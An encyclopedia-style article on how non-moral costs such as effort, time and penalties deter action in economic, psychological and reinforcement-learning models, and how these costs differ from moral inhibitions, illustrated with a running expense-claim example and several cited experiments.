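# Non-moral costs of action as deterrents in models of decision-making

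## What a cost of action is and how it enters a choice

A practical cost, or non-moral cost, is any burden of performing an act that counts against the act without implying that it is wrong. Examples include effort, time, stress, trouble, money and the risk of a penalty. Suppose an employee could collect $60 by adding a false dinner to an expense claim, but decides against it because the form takes two hours. She has no moral objection, and would file the false claim if the form took ten minutes. A moral inhibition, meaning a disposition not to perform an act because the agent takes it to be wrong, need not depend on how long the form takes.

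### The basic rule

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists describe cases like this one with the same few terms. An agent is whatever chooses, whether a person, an animal, a firm or a program. An act is one of the agent's options, which usually include doing nothing. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants something, and it is higher the more the agent wants it. A deterrent is anything that makes an agent reject an act it would otherwise have chosen.

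Write B for the benefit the agent expects from the act, C for the cost of performing it, and V for the value of the best alternative. The agent acts if

B − C > V.

V is also the opportunity cost of the act, the value of the best alternative that the agent gives up by acting.

Suppose the employee measures everything in dollars. The false dinner brings her $60. She would pay $40 to avoid two hours of tedious form-filling, and the best other use of those two hours, an evening with a book, is worth $30 to her. B − C is $20, which is less than $30, so she reads the book. With the ten-minute form, the tedium shrinks to about $3 and the lost reading to $2.50. B − C is then about $57, so she files the claim. She would also file it on the old form if the false dinner were worth $100, since $100 − $40 leaves $60, which is more than the evening is worth. Her threshold on the old form is $70, the sum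 of the tedium and the evening.

The evening must be counted only once in the sum, so someone who includes it in C has to leave it out of V. A cost does not always deter action. An employee who stands to gain $200 bears the same tedium and loses the same evening, but files the claim anyway.

### Costs that lower the odds

Real agents are less tidy than this. The same employee, facing the same form, might file a false claim in March and not in April. Models of choice therefore often replace the strict rule with a graded one, the softmax rule, in which each option has a probability that rises with its utility. To get the probabilities, one raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power β times the utility of each option, then divides each result by the sum of them all. With only two options the formula reduces to

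P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(B − C − V))).

The parameter β sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in utility. At β = 0 it chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the strict rule. The variation in its choices may come from real randomness in the agent or from influences the modeller has not measured.

With β at 0.05 per dollar, and the benefit and the evening as before, the employee's behaviour depends on the tedium as follows.

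| Tedium of the form (C) | Strict rule | Probability of a false claim under softmax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | files | 82% |
| $40 | does not file | 38% |
| $80 | does not file | 8% |
| $160 | does not file | 0.15% |

Every additional $14 or so of cost halves the odds of a false claim, but no finite cost reduces them to zero. The remaining risk adds up when the opportunity recurs. An employee with an 8% chance of cheating each month, independently of the other months, has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in a year.

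Behaviour in the laboratory looks more like the right-hand column than the middle one. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people choose between two decks of cards 500 times. Each card showed a number, and participants judged whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour matched the previous trial's 90% of the time in one deck and only 10% in the other, so the second deck required far more switching between tasks. Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

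The mental work itself seems to have counted against the harder deck, since neither saving time nor avoiding mistakes explains the preference for the easier one. The experimenters had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever their pace, which removed the obvious motive for hurrying. The fourteen participants who made proportionally more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve participants said they had not noticed any difference in switching, and they chose the easier deck on 71% of trials.

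Under a softmax rule with equal rewards, a rate of 68% corresponds to a difference in cost, multiplied by β, of about 0.75. The rate is an average over people who differed a good deal, so it doesn't describe any particular participant. Participants also had to do one of the two tasks, so the rate is only indirect evidence about holding back from an act altogether. The size of the preference seems stable, as *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a rate of 65% for the less demanding option in a much larger sample of 811 people.

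### What a cost of acting is not

Things other than tedium could keep the false claim out of the post, and they enter the rule in different places.

If the claim succeeds, the firm loses $60, which is a harm in the outcome. This loss affects the employee's choice only if she cares about the firm, in which case it lowers B. She bears the tedium while she fills in the form, whether or not the claim succeeds. Kool and colleagues similarly observe that most costs of action, such as monetary loss or social exclusion, come from the action's effects on the environment, whereas the cost of effort is intrinsic to the action. A penalty such as a fine fits this division awkwardly because it comes after the act and from outside. It is still a practical cost as defined above, because it is a burden the agent incurs by acting and it can affect the choice of someone who sees nothing wrong in the act.

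Uncertainty about success reduces the expected benefit. If the claim has a probability p of going through, the rule becomes pB − C > V. An employee who would pad a claim for a certain $100 will refuse when p falls to 0.6, since 60 − 40 is less than 30, although the form is no more tedious than before. People can also trade effort against the chance of success. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden, 2018) describes experiments by Dennis Holding and co-workers in which people had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. They could check several circuits, which took more work but was more likely to succeed, or check just one. Tired participants chose the quick check more often than rested ones. Fatigue had apparently made them more averse to effort, so they accepted worse odds to avoid it.

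Inability differs from cost in that no benefit can overcome it. An employee without access to the claims system cannot file the false claim, however much she would gain. Raising the benefit is therefore a rough test for telling the two apart. Massar and colleagues apply the distinction to fatigue, where poor performance probably reflects some mixture of reduced capacity and reduced willingness. In some of the studies they cite, money improved the performance of tired people, which suggests reduced willingness, though they also cite a study as an exception. A bonus that restores performance shows that the capacity was there all along, but one that fails is weaker evidence of inability, because it may have been too small.

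### Kinds of practical cost

Psychologists have studied effort more than any other cost. *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* adopts a definition of effort as a felt increase in mental or physical activity in pursuit of a goal, but describes the notion as broad and debatable. Carrying a sofa upstairs takes physical effort, and working out beforehand how to turn it on the landing takes mental effort. Time is a separate cost, since an hour in a waiting room takes hardly any effort. Stress covers the fear and strain that come with an act, such as lying to an auditor. Trouble is the everyday word for what public administration researchers call hassle costs, meaning the time, paperwork, travel or inconvenience that a procedure imposes on the person who goes through it. Money is a direct cost, in the form of fees and expenses.

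The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. A 5% chance of a $400 fine is an expected penalty of $20, which raises a risk-neutral employee's threshold for the false dinner from $70 to $90.

Adding a fine to a tedious evening in this way assumes that different kinds of cost share a scale. People do trade one kind for another. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites an experiment in which participants were willing to endure physical pain to avoid mental effort. This makes a common scale plausible but doesn't establish its shape. Massar and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether a single function can describe even the costs of effort.

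An activity that burdens one person may not burden another. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept that people and animals tend to avoid effort, but they review extensive evidence that effort can also add value, sometimes making the same result more rewarding. In two of the experiments in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, the levels of demand were fairly close, and participants were indifferent on the whole, though some preferred the harder version. Whether something is a cost, and how large a cost, therefore depends on the agent and the occasion, so paperwork will not deter someone who enjoys it.

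### Jevons and Hull

Economists had a version of the rule well before psychologists ran experiments on it. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons took Adam Smith's idea that the real price of a thing is the "toil and trouble" of acquiring it and turned it into a calculation. The problem of economics, he wrote, is to "satisfy our wants to the utmost with the least effort". He defined labour as painful exertion of mind or body undergone at least partly for the sake of some later good, and he treated it as a disutility, or negative utility.

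His question was when a worker stops, where the employee's was whether to start. The pain of work changes over the day. Getting going is irksome, the next few hours may be agreeable, and after that exhaustion makes each further hour worse than the one before. Meanwhile each further unit of produce is worth less to the worker than the last. Let t be the hours worked, x the produce, u its utility and l the accumulated pain. The worker stops when

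(du/dx) × (dx/dt) = dl/dt.

The left side is the utility that a little more work would bring, and the right side is the pain it would cause. In practice, the worker can apply the test every quarter of an hour, and keeps working as long as the next quarter-hour brings more pleasure than pain.

Jevons also saw that a higher reward does not always lead people to do more of an activity. If a workman's pay rises from sixpence to ninepence an hour, he earns more for each hour, but he is also better off and needs the extra money less. Jevons thought the second effect was usually stronger. He cited reports that English workmen had worked longer hours when food became more expensive, and he noted that mill-hands preferred shorter hours as their real wages improved. In the basic rule, B is what the gain is worth to this agent now, which can fall while the sum of money stays the same.

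The American psychologist Clark Hull, who studied learning, published his law of less work in 1943 (quoted by Kool and colleagues). According to this law, when two or more ways of reaching the same reward have worked equally well and equally often, an organism will gradually learn to take the one that requires the least work. The law covers only equal rewards, so by itself it does not specify how much extra reward would make an organism accept a given amount of extra work. As a mechanism, Hull supposed that every response leaves behind a state that works against repeating it, which he called reactive inhibition. Solomon (1948) organised a review of the early research around this theory, arguing that all responses involve work and that effort is therefore a variable in almost every experiment on behaviour.

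Hull had physical work in mind, but later writers took for granted that his law also applied to thinking. Nobody had tested this directly, which prompted the experiments with the two decks. Kool and Botvinick (2014) then brought the two traditions together by treating mental effort as a choice between labour and leisure, much as economists treat a working day. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) call it widely accepted that people refrain from mental effort unless a sufficiently valuable reward compensates them.

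### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Hull's organism discovers by experience which path is cheaper. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, gives this idea a mathematical form. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its situation, and selects an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, and assigns to every state a probability for each available action; softmax is one way to compute these probabilities. The agent's aim is to find a policy that makes the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible. Usually that sum is discounted, which means that a reward loses value with each step of delay. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total, or return, is

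G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In reinforcement learning, a cost of acting is a negative reward. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. This works even if the robot doesn't experience the steps as tiring.

Discounting matters because costs tend to come before gains. Suppose that a false claim takes four steps of form-filling at −10 each and brings a reward of 60 on the fifth, and that stopping brings 0. Without discounting, the return is 20. With γ at 0.9 it falls to about 5, and with γ at 0.8 it is about −5, so an agent with γ at 0.8 never starts. But the return includes only future rewards. If someone else has already completed half the form, the same agent's return from finishing it is about 20, so it will file the claim.

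## How a practical cost differs from a moral inhibition

Two women at the same firm each decide not to add a dinner they never ate to their expense claims. The first finds the form too much trouble. The second thinks a false claim is theft. Their claims look identical, but different changes would lead the two women to cheat.

A practical cost deters an agent when she would perform the act if the burden shrank or the gain grew, even though her opinion of the act stayed the same. A moral inhibition deters her when she holds back because she believes the act is wrong, and would perform it for the same gain and with the same burden if she lost that belief. The belief need not be correct. Someone who thinks it wrong to work on a Sunday has a moral inhibition against Sunday work even if Sunday work is harmless. The inhibition need not be strong either, and is still moral if it gives way under pressure.

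A practical cost and a moral inhibition can deter the same agent at once. An honest employee who also hates forms will stay honest if the firm shortens the form. If she loses her scruples while the form stays long, she still won't bother to cheat for $60. An observer who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither the form's length nor her scruples made any difference.

### Four marks and their exceptions

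Offering more money does not reliably distinguish a practical cost from a moral inhibition. The first employee will fill in the form for $100, while the second may turn down $1,000 and even $10,000, but perhaps only because the offer is too low. A man with a severe dread of paperwork might want $50,000 to fill in the form and have no objection to fraud. He would refuse any ordinary sum, just as someone with a moral objection might.

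Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) ran into this difficulty in *The price of your soul*, when they offered people money to contradict their values. Each of the 43 participants chose one statement about themselves from each of 62 pairs, on matters ranging from Pepsi and Coke to the killing of innocent people. For each answer, participants could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or refuse to sell the answer. Two ten-sided dice set the offer, and anyone who had asked for less than the roll received the amount rolled. On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, though individuals ranged from 8.1% to 100%.

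The researchers classed the withheld answers as sacred but acknowledged that a refusal could mean either that the value was not for sale or that the offer was too low. Selling an answer also earned less than it appeared to, because participants received the average over all their items, sold and unsold. If unsold items counted as zero, selling one answer for $100 added only about $1.60 to the final payment. But the signature did not commit anyone to do anything.

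A person can yield to an inducement and still have a moral objection to the act. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who comes upon a captain about to execute twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. It would be odd to infer that Jim had no moral objection to killing and only needed a large enough inducement, since he wouldn't shoot the man for a million dollars. The kind of inducement that sways a person is therefore better evidence of a moral inhibition than its size. Even so, a person who takes a million-dollar bribe and despises himself for it had a moral inhibition that the money overcame.

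Removing the burden avoids having to guess how much money is enough. If the firm replaces the two-hour expense form with a single click, the employee who was deterred by the form starts to cheat, while the one who thinks cheating is wrong still doesn't. Habit can look like principle, since someone who gave up on expenses years ago may never look at the new form. Some moral inhibitions also end when a burden is removed, because the burden made the act wrong. A woman who would never jump a queue has no objection to walking straight to the counter when nobody is waiting. Her inhibition concerned a burden on other people, whereas a practical cost falls on the agent. Changing the cost can also change how people see the act, as when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for late collection and more parents came late.

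Suppose next that an assistant offers to fill in the form. The first employee accepts gladly, but the second refuses because she would still be taking the firm's money. This test fails when delegating the task does not remove the practical cost. If auditors hold the recipient of the money responsible, the recipient risks dismissal no matter who fills in the form. The test also fails for moral rules that concern only what a person does herself. Some doctors who refuse to perform an abortion for reasons of conscience will refer the patient to a colleague, while others regard a referral as taking part.

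The last way to tell the two apart is by how people feel and explain themselves afterwards. The first employee may be annoyed at missing the $60, while the second has nothing to regret. Had they gone ahead, the first would be tired and the second guilty. (Stress is a disputed case, since the strain of lying to an auditor may be an ordinary burden or a form of guilt.) People do not always know their own motives. The card-players, for example, preferred the easier deck without noticing that it was easier. Berns and colleagues asked 28 of their participants, six to fourteen months later, how they had arrived at their choices. Participants cited right and wrong for 73.2% of the answers they had refused to sell, against 27.8% of those they had offered. Refusing to sell and citing right and wrong clearly go together, but people gave some other explanation for more than a quarter of the supposedly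 sacred answers.

Guilt is also an uncertain guide because people can feel it even when they had no acceptable option. The economist Timur Kuran calls this condition moral overload in a model described in *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014). A man who believes he owes forty hours a week to his job and sixty to his sick father will fail one of them whatever he does, and may feel the same guilt as someone who neglected his father out of laziness.

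### Incapacity, constraint and commitment

People with a moral inhibition often say that they can't do the act, and a larger gain may move the honest employee no more than it would move a colleague without access to the claims system. Williams took this way of speaking seriously in "Moral Incapacity" (1993). A person who lacks the strength or nerve for an act might try it and fail. Someone morally incapable of it doesn't try, though she might well succeed if she did. Williams located the difference in deliberation. She considers what the act involves and concludes that she can't do it, or would conclude this if she thought about it. The conclusion expresses her character, and she can give reasons for it. The dread of forms has causes, but a man who has it need not regard it as a reason for anyone to stay honest.

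On this account, a moral inhibition often works before a person weighs costs and benefits. Most people who fill in an expense form never compare the money they could gain by claiming a made-up dinner with the trouble of adding it, because making one up doesn't occur to them.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a different account, which concerns the structure of moral rules more than character. A person who objects to rights violations might make it her goal to reduce them, in which case she would violate one person's rights whenever this prevented two similar violations elsewhere. Or she might treat rights as side constraints, which limit what she may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations by others. An employee whose goal was less fraud would file one false claim if that stopped two colleagues from filing theirs, while an employee under a side constraint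 would refuse. Nozick left open whether side constraints may give way to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", so even his account doesn't require a moral inhibition to hold whatever the consequences.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment by how each relates to the agent's own welfare. If the thought of someone else's torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If the thought doesn't affect your own welfare but you consider torture wrong and are ready to act against it, you act from commitment. The clearest case of commitment is choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative.

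Sen illustrated the point with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got. If the first boy had wanted the small apple out of sympathy with his friend, he would have no complaint. His annoyance makes sense only if he cared about how each of them chose as well as who ended up with which apple.

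The basic rule can easily represent sympathy by giving an employee who cares about the firm's loss a lower B. It has trouble representing commitment, because B, C and V are meant to measure what the agent wants for herself or for people she cares about, and the committed employee's refusal doesn't depend on those amounts.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

In "Protected Values" (1997), Baron and Spranca studied values that people say they will not trade for anything else, especially money. They proposed that such values come from rules about action, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. As this predicts, across five experiments people with a protected value tended to see an obligation that held regardless of what others thought, to care about whether they themselves did the damage, and to become angry at the suggestion of a trade. They also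 tended to regard a small violation as about as bad as a large one. Practical costs usually increase with quantity, so filling out two forms is about twice as tedious as filling out one.

Refusals of this kind are less firm than they sound. In later experiments, Baron and Leshner (2000) found that people who had called a value absolute often made exceptions once they had thought of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and improbable. Some of the apparent absoluteness probably comes from a lack of practice in imagining hard cases.

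*Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, uses the definition of a sacred value common in this literature, which is a value that people treat as having an infinite or transcendental meaning that rules out comparisons and exchanges. Philip Tetlock calls exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) had people judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between two children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Weighing is normally the right response to a cost, so disapproval of the weighing itself suggests that the participants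 did not regard the child's life as just another cost to be weighed.

Several groups have looked for the distinction in the brain. Berns and colleagues found more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex when people saw statements about values they later refused to sell. Earlier studies had linked these regions to judgements of right and wrong and to the retrieval of rules. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports that in supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, an armed Islamist group, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, was less active during decisions about sacred values than during decisions about other values. The researchers considered this consistent with less calculation of costs and benefits. Both interpretations infer how people think from which brain regions are active, which is weak evidence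 because each region takes part in many tasks. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a recent review, adds that the most direct evidence on high-stakes commitment comes from people selected for their extreme ideology and may not hold for others.

### The rewriting objection

An economist may reply that all of this describes a large cost in elevated language. The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent whose choices are consistent behaves as if she ranked her options from best to worst.
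2. A utility function can represent such a ranking by assigning a higher number to each option that she ranks higher.
3. The function may take acts as well as outcomes into account, so it can subtract an amount K whenever the agent does something she considers wrong.
4. If K exceeds every gain on offer, she never does it.
5. An amount subtracted for performing an act is a cost of the act.
6. A moral inhibition is therefore a cost, and differs from the tedium of a form only in size.

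Economists call K a moral cost. Adding it changes the basic rule to B − C − K > V, and Tippit's survey contains several similar formulas. Kuran adds a term to utility that turns negative when a choice falls short of the agent's values. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina permit an act only if its benefits exceed its costs plus K, which makes K a threshold that a large enough benefit can override.

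The first four steps are mostly sound. The second has an exception, since no ordinary utility function can represent an agent who always puts duty first and money second if both vary continuously. The exception disappears when the list of options is finite. The fifth step goes wrong because it uses "cost" for anything that a modeller subtracts. Sen had made a similar complaint about economists who define a person's interests by whatever she chooses. On that definition, only an inconsistent person can fail to pursue her own interests, and we learn nothing about anyone from the claim that everyone pursues them.

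K and C can both be written as dollar amounts, but different things make them rise or fall. Take an honest employee with a K of $1,000, who finds the old form as tedious as before. She will cheat for anything above $1,070, the sum of the tedium, the lost evening and the moral cost. A form-hater with no scruples and a C of $1,040 has the same threshold. When the firm introduces the ten-minute form, her threshold falls to about $1,005, and his to about $90 if his dread shrinks in proportion to the time. If both instead become convinced that the firm has cheated them of overtime and that padding a claim is only fair, her K disappears and her threshold on the old form drops to $70, while his stays at $1,070.

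Adding a term can also give different results from excluding an option. Tippit describes two proposals by the philosopher Joseph Heath. In the first, the agent removes the forbidden acts and then picks the best of the remainder. In the second, she scores each act for moral appropriateness and adds this score to the expected utility of its outcomes. In Heath's numerical example, the most appropriate act scores 10 for appropriateness and 3.2 for its outcomes, for a total of 13.2. A forbidden act scores 0 and 5.8. The agent avoids the forbidden act under either procedure, even though its outcomes are better. But if its outcomes became two and a half times as good, its total would rise to 14.5, and an agent using the second procedure would perform it, while one using the first would still refuse.

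### What people want to know

Economists can also separate a constraint from a preference by giving the agent a chance to learn more before she acts. Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, uses the example of someone who enjoys grapes but suspects that the growers exploit farm workers. Her enjoyment is v, a number between 0 and 1. The harm counts as 1 if it occurs, and she assigns it probability q.

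An agent with moral preferences gets v − q from buying the grapes, and buys if q is no greater than v. An agent with a moral rule gets the full v from buying if q is at or below some limit, and never buys above it. If the limit equals v, the two agents make the same choice at every value of q, so an observer who knows their beliefs can't tell them apart, as the rewriting objection would lead one to expect.

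Suppose that v is 0.5, both agents put the probability of harm at 0.3, and a free and conclusive report on the growers is available. Both would buy the grapes without it. The agent with moral preferences still reads the report, so that she can buy if the growers are innocent and abstain if they are not. The agent with a rule doesn't read it, because she already has permission to buy and could only lose that permission by reading it.

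If both start at 0.8, neither would buy without more evidence. The first again reads the full report. The second prefers a source that lowers her belief to exactly 0.5 as often as possible. Her beliefs after hearing the evidence must still average 0.8, so the best source leaves her at 0.5 in 40% of cases and certain of harm in the other 60%. She buys only in the first 40%, and half of those purchases do harm.

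| Initial probability of harm | Agent | Chance of buying | Chance of causing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | moral preferences | 70% | 0% |
| 0.3 | moral rule | 100% | 30% |
| 0.8 | moral preferences | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | moral rule | 40% | 20% |

Rabin proves that, whatever the various sources of information cost, the agent with the rule is at least as likely to cause harm as the agent with moral preferences. But when a conclusive investigation is expensive, the agent with moral preferences may pay for it while the agent with the rule settles for a cheap, partial one. The agent with moral preferences may then buy more often, without causing harm.

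As Rabin puts it, "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." A practical cost belongs with preferences. The first employee would like to know exactly how long the form takes, because that helps her decide. A colleague with a rule against hurting struggling employers may prefer not to see the firm's accounts. Deliberate ignorance is therefore a further sign of a moral inhibition, since tedium alone gives a person no reason to avoid information.

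The second agent can also be described by a utility function, one that drops suddenly when q passes the limit. But this function depends on her beliefs in a way that standard expected-utility theory doesn't allow, and Rabin classes it as a departure from that theory. Describing her inhibition as a cost therefore means giving up the ordinary notion of a cost. Rabin's result also has a limit, because his rule-follower wants to pursue her own interest and treats morality as an obstacle. If she also holds herself fully responsible for what she chooses to find out, she behaves much like the agent with moral preferences. So the conscientious employee reads the accounts, and her willingness to read them doesn't make her honesty a matter of cost.

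### Infinite costs

The objector could also make K infinite. No gain could then outweigh it, so the employee's honesty would be absolute but still part of the utility function.

Modelling a moral inhibition as an infinite cost works as long as the agent knows which acts are wrong. It fails under uncertainty, because any positive probability of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. Suppose an honest employee has a one-in-a-million chance of having mistyped a receipt and claiming money that isn't hers. She faces the same infinite expected cost as a deliberate fraudster, so she can't submit a genuine claim. Filing nothing doesn't help if it carries a tiny risk of another absolute wrong, because every option then has a value of minus infinity and the model can't rank them.

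Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody knows for certain whether he is doing it on purpose. A theory that forbids killing the innocent has to specify how sure one must be of his guilt before shooting. A prohibition that applied only when he was certainly innocent would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. The natural compromise is to permit shooting if the probability of his innocence is below a threshold, say 5%.

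Smith and Jackson then add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The threshold permits each shooting considered on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8%, so the threshold forbids shooting both.

One solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy discounting and notes that it lets absolute prohibitions give enough guidance under risk. The employee could then file her genuine claim. But the strategy needs care because, as the pair of skiers shows, many risks that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that isn't.

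Smith and Jackson criticize a theory of what people ought to do, but their arithmetic applies equally to a description of how someone behaves. No one acts as if every risk of wrongdoing were infinitely bad. Anyone who rewrites a moral inhibition as a cost K must therefore make K finite and accept that some gain would be enough to make the agent do the act. That is probably right for most people and most wrongs. The inhibition is still not a practical cost, because it depends on the agent's view of the act even when a gain can outweigh it.

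### When a choice may not count

*Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) describes an experiment designed to detect concern for an act itself, separately from its results. In it, a moral choice might have no effect. People decided how much of a sum of money to give to a charity and sealed their decisions in anonymous envelopes. A public random draw then determined whether the experimenters carried out a decision or shredded it unread. If they shredded it, the charity received an amount fixed in advance, either nothing or the whole sum.

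Let w be the sum, d the donation, k the fixed amount and π the probability that the decision takes effect. Someone who cares only about results, including the charity's income, chooses d to maximise

π u(w − d, d) + (1 − π) u(w − k, k).

The second term doesn't contain d, so lowering π makes the decision less important but doesn't change the best donation. If $3 is better than $2 when the choice is certain to count, it is still better when the choice has a one in a hundred chance of counting. Chen and Schonger show that this result holds under a much weaker assumption than expected-utility theory, namely that people never prefer a gamble that gives them a smaller chance of reaching every level of satisfaction. Someone who puts duty strictly before results also gives the same amount at every π.

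A person with both kinds of motive behaves differently. Suppose she values her own money and also gets a benefit b(d) from choosing to give d, whether or not the envelope survives. She keeps increasing d until the benefit of choosing to give one more dollar equals π, the chance that she will lose it. If each further dollar adds less to b than the last, she gives more when π is lower, because doing her duty then has a lower expected cost.

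In the laboratory, average donations rose from 25% of the sum when the decision had a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect to 38% when the chance was 3 in 16. With only 71 participants, the regression estimate was significant only at the 10% level, though a comparison of medians gave stronger evidence. In an online version with 902 participants, donations rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1 in 100 chance. That effect was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation in giving.

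Chen and Schonger tested two rival explanations. The first is that participants were aiming at a certain expected income for the charity. If so, when their decision was unlikely to be carried out, they should have given more if shredding left the charity with nothing and less if shredding gave it everything. In the laboratory they gave more in both conditions, with donations rising from 28% to 40% in one and from 20% to 34% in the other. The second is that participants thought less carefully about choices that were unlikely to matter and fell back on a generous rule of thumb, but they spent about as much time on these choices as on the others. A third explanation, that participants wanted to think well of themselves, is harder to exclude. Shredding hides a decision from everyone except the person who made it, and that person can feel generous about a decision that will probably cost them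 nothing.

The results suggest that some people care about the choice itself, which the outcome-based version of B leaves out. They fit poorly with the view that cost doesn't affect moral motives, since people gave more when giving was less likely to cost them anything. The method can't show whether a participant who ignores the probability cares only about duty or only about results.

### Persistence as the cost rises

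*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Yale, proposes testing artificial agents' moral motivation by their sensitivity to cost. It starts with the example of a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or to impress a date. One could move the date to another shift or lengthen the shifts, and see who stays. Even a sincere volunteer gives up eventually, so the test measures how quickly help declines as the cost increases. This persistence is called cost insensitivity.

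A volunteer who keeps going despite the cost might be indifferent to costs in general. Mao and colleagues therefore call one agent's behaviour more moral than another's only if the first agent is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant and still responds sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

One experiment placed two reinforcement-learning agents, one tall and one short, in a simple two-dimensional world. The tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and got the same reward for any fruit. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and failed in 70% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. Helping meant that the tall agent picked a yellow fruit the short agent had tried and failed to take, then dropped it, and the short agent ate it. A desert without fruit could separate the yellow fruit from the red. The wider the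 desert, the more time the tall agent lost by crossing it to help.

The tall agent's motive to help was a term in its reward. At each step the program subtracted β × max(own recent reward − partner's recent reward, 0), so the tall agent lost reward whenever it had recently done better than its partner. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in deserts up to 15 units wide, then tested them in deserts up to 20 units wide. As the desert widened, the agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with β at 0.5. The agent with β at 0.25 stopped helping as soon as helping had a cost.

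Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about the morality of these agents, because they had not run the morally neutral comparison and the persistent agent might have been inflexible about everything. They doubted that it would pass such a test. They suspected that if they removed the short agent, the tall one would not detect the change and would go on as before.

Passing both conditions would not have answered the rewriting objection either. The experimenters built the motive as a quantity to trade against fruit, with β as the exchange rate, and agents with a higher β gave up more fruit. The experiment therefore supports using the measure to detect how strong a motive is. It can't show whether a motive is a constraint or a quantity with a large weight, because all three agents were built with weighted quantities.

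This experiment also differs from a test of restraint because it raises the cost of helping to find the point at which the agent stops. An inhibition keeps an agent from doing something, so raising the cost of a wrong act would only give the agent another reason to avoid it. A test of inhibition has to make wrongdoing easier or more profitable and record whether the agent then does wrong.

To test whether effort deters false claims, the firm could cut the time needed to complete the expense form from two hours to ten minutes. It would then count claims for false dinners and, as a neutral comparison, genuine claims that employees had previously not bothered to submit. If genuine claims rise and false claims don't, effort deters employees in general, but something else holds them back from fraud. If neither rises, employees may not have noticed the new form. The risk of detection would have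 to stay the same, or be negligible, because an employee who fears dismissal would produce the same pattern as an honest one. The experimenter could then raise the value of a false claim step by step to see whether any sum they can afford to offer overcomes the restraint.

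## Effort as a cost

Psychologists also measure the cost of effort by raising a reward until someone accepts it. In a typical experiment, a person chooses between an easy task for little money and a hard task for more. Suppose she can have $1 for doing nothing, and she will squeeze a stiff handle for $3 but not for $2. The squeeze then costs her between $1 and $2. The experimenter narrows this range with further offers until reaching her indifference point, the offer at which she has no preference between the two options. Effort discounting is the fall in the subjective value of a reward as the effort needed to obtain it rises.

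### Grips, memory and attention

Physical effort is the easier kind to measure. The experimenter records how hard each participant can squeeze a grip device and sets the demands as percentages of that maximum, so that stronger and weaker participants face comparable tasks.

Studying mental effort requires a task whose difficulty the experimenter can raise in steps. One such task is the n-back, which varies the load on memory. Items appear one at a time, and the participant reports whether each matches the item shown n places earlier, which is easy when n is one and hard when n is four. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, let people choose between a harder level for more money and the easiest level for less, and found that they valued rewards less as the memory load rose. In a demand-selection task, such as the experiment with two decks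 of cards described earlier, both options pay the same, so people's choices can show which option they prefer to avoid, but not how much money would persuade them to take it.

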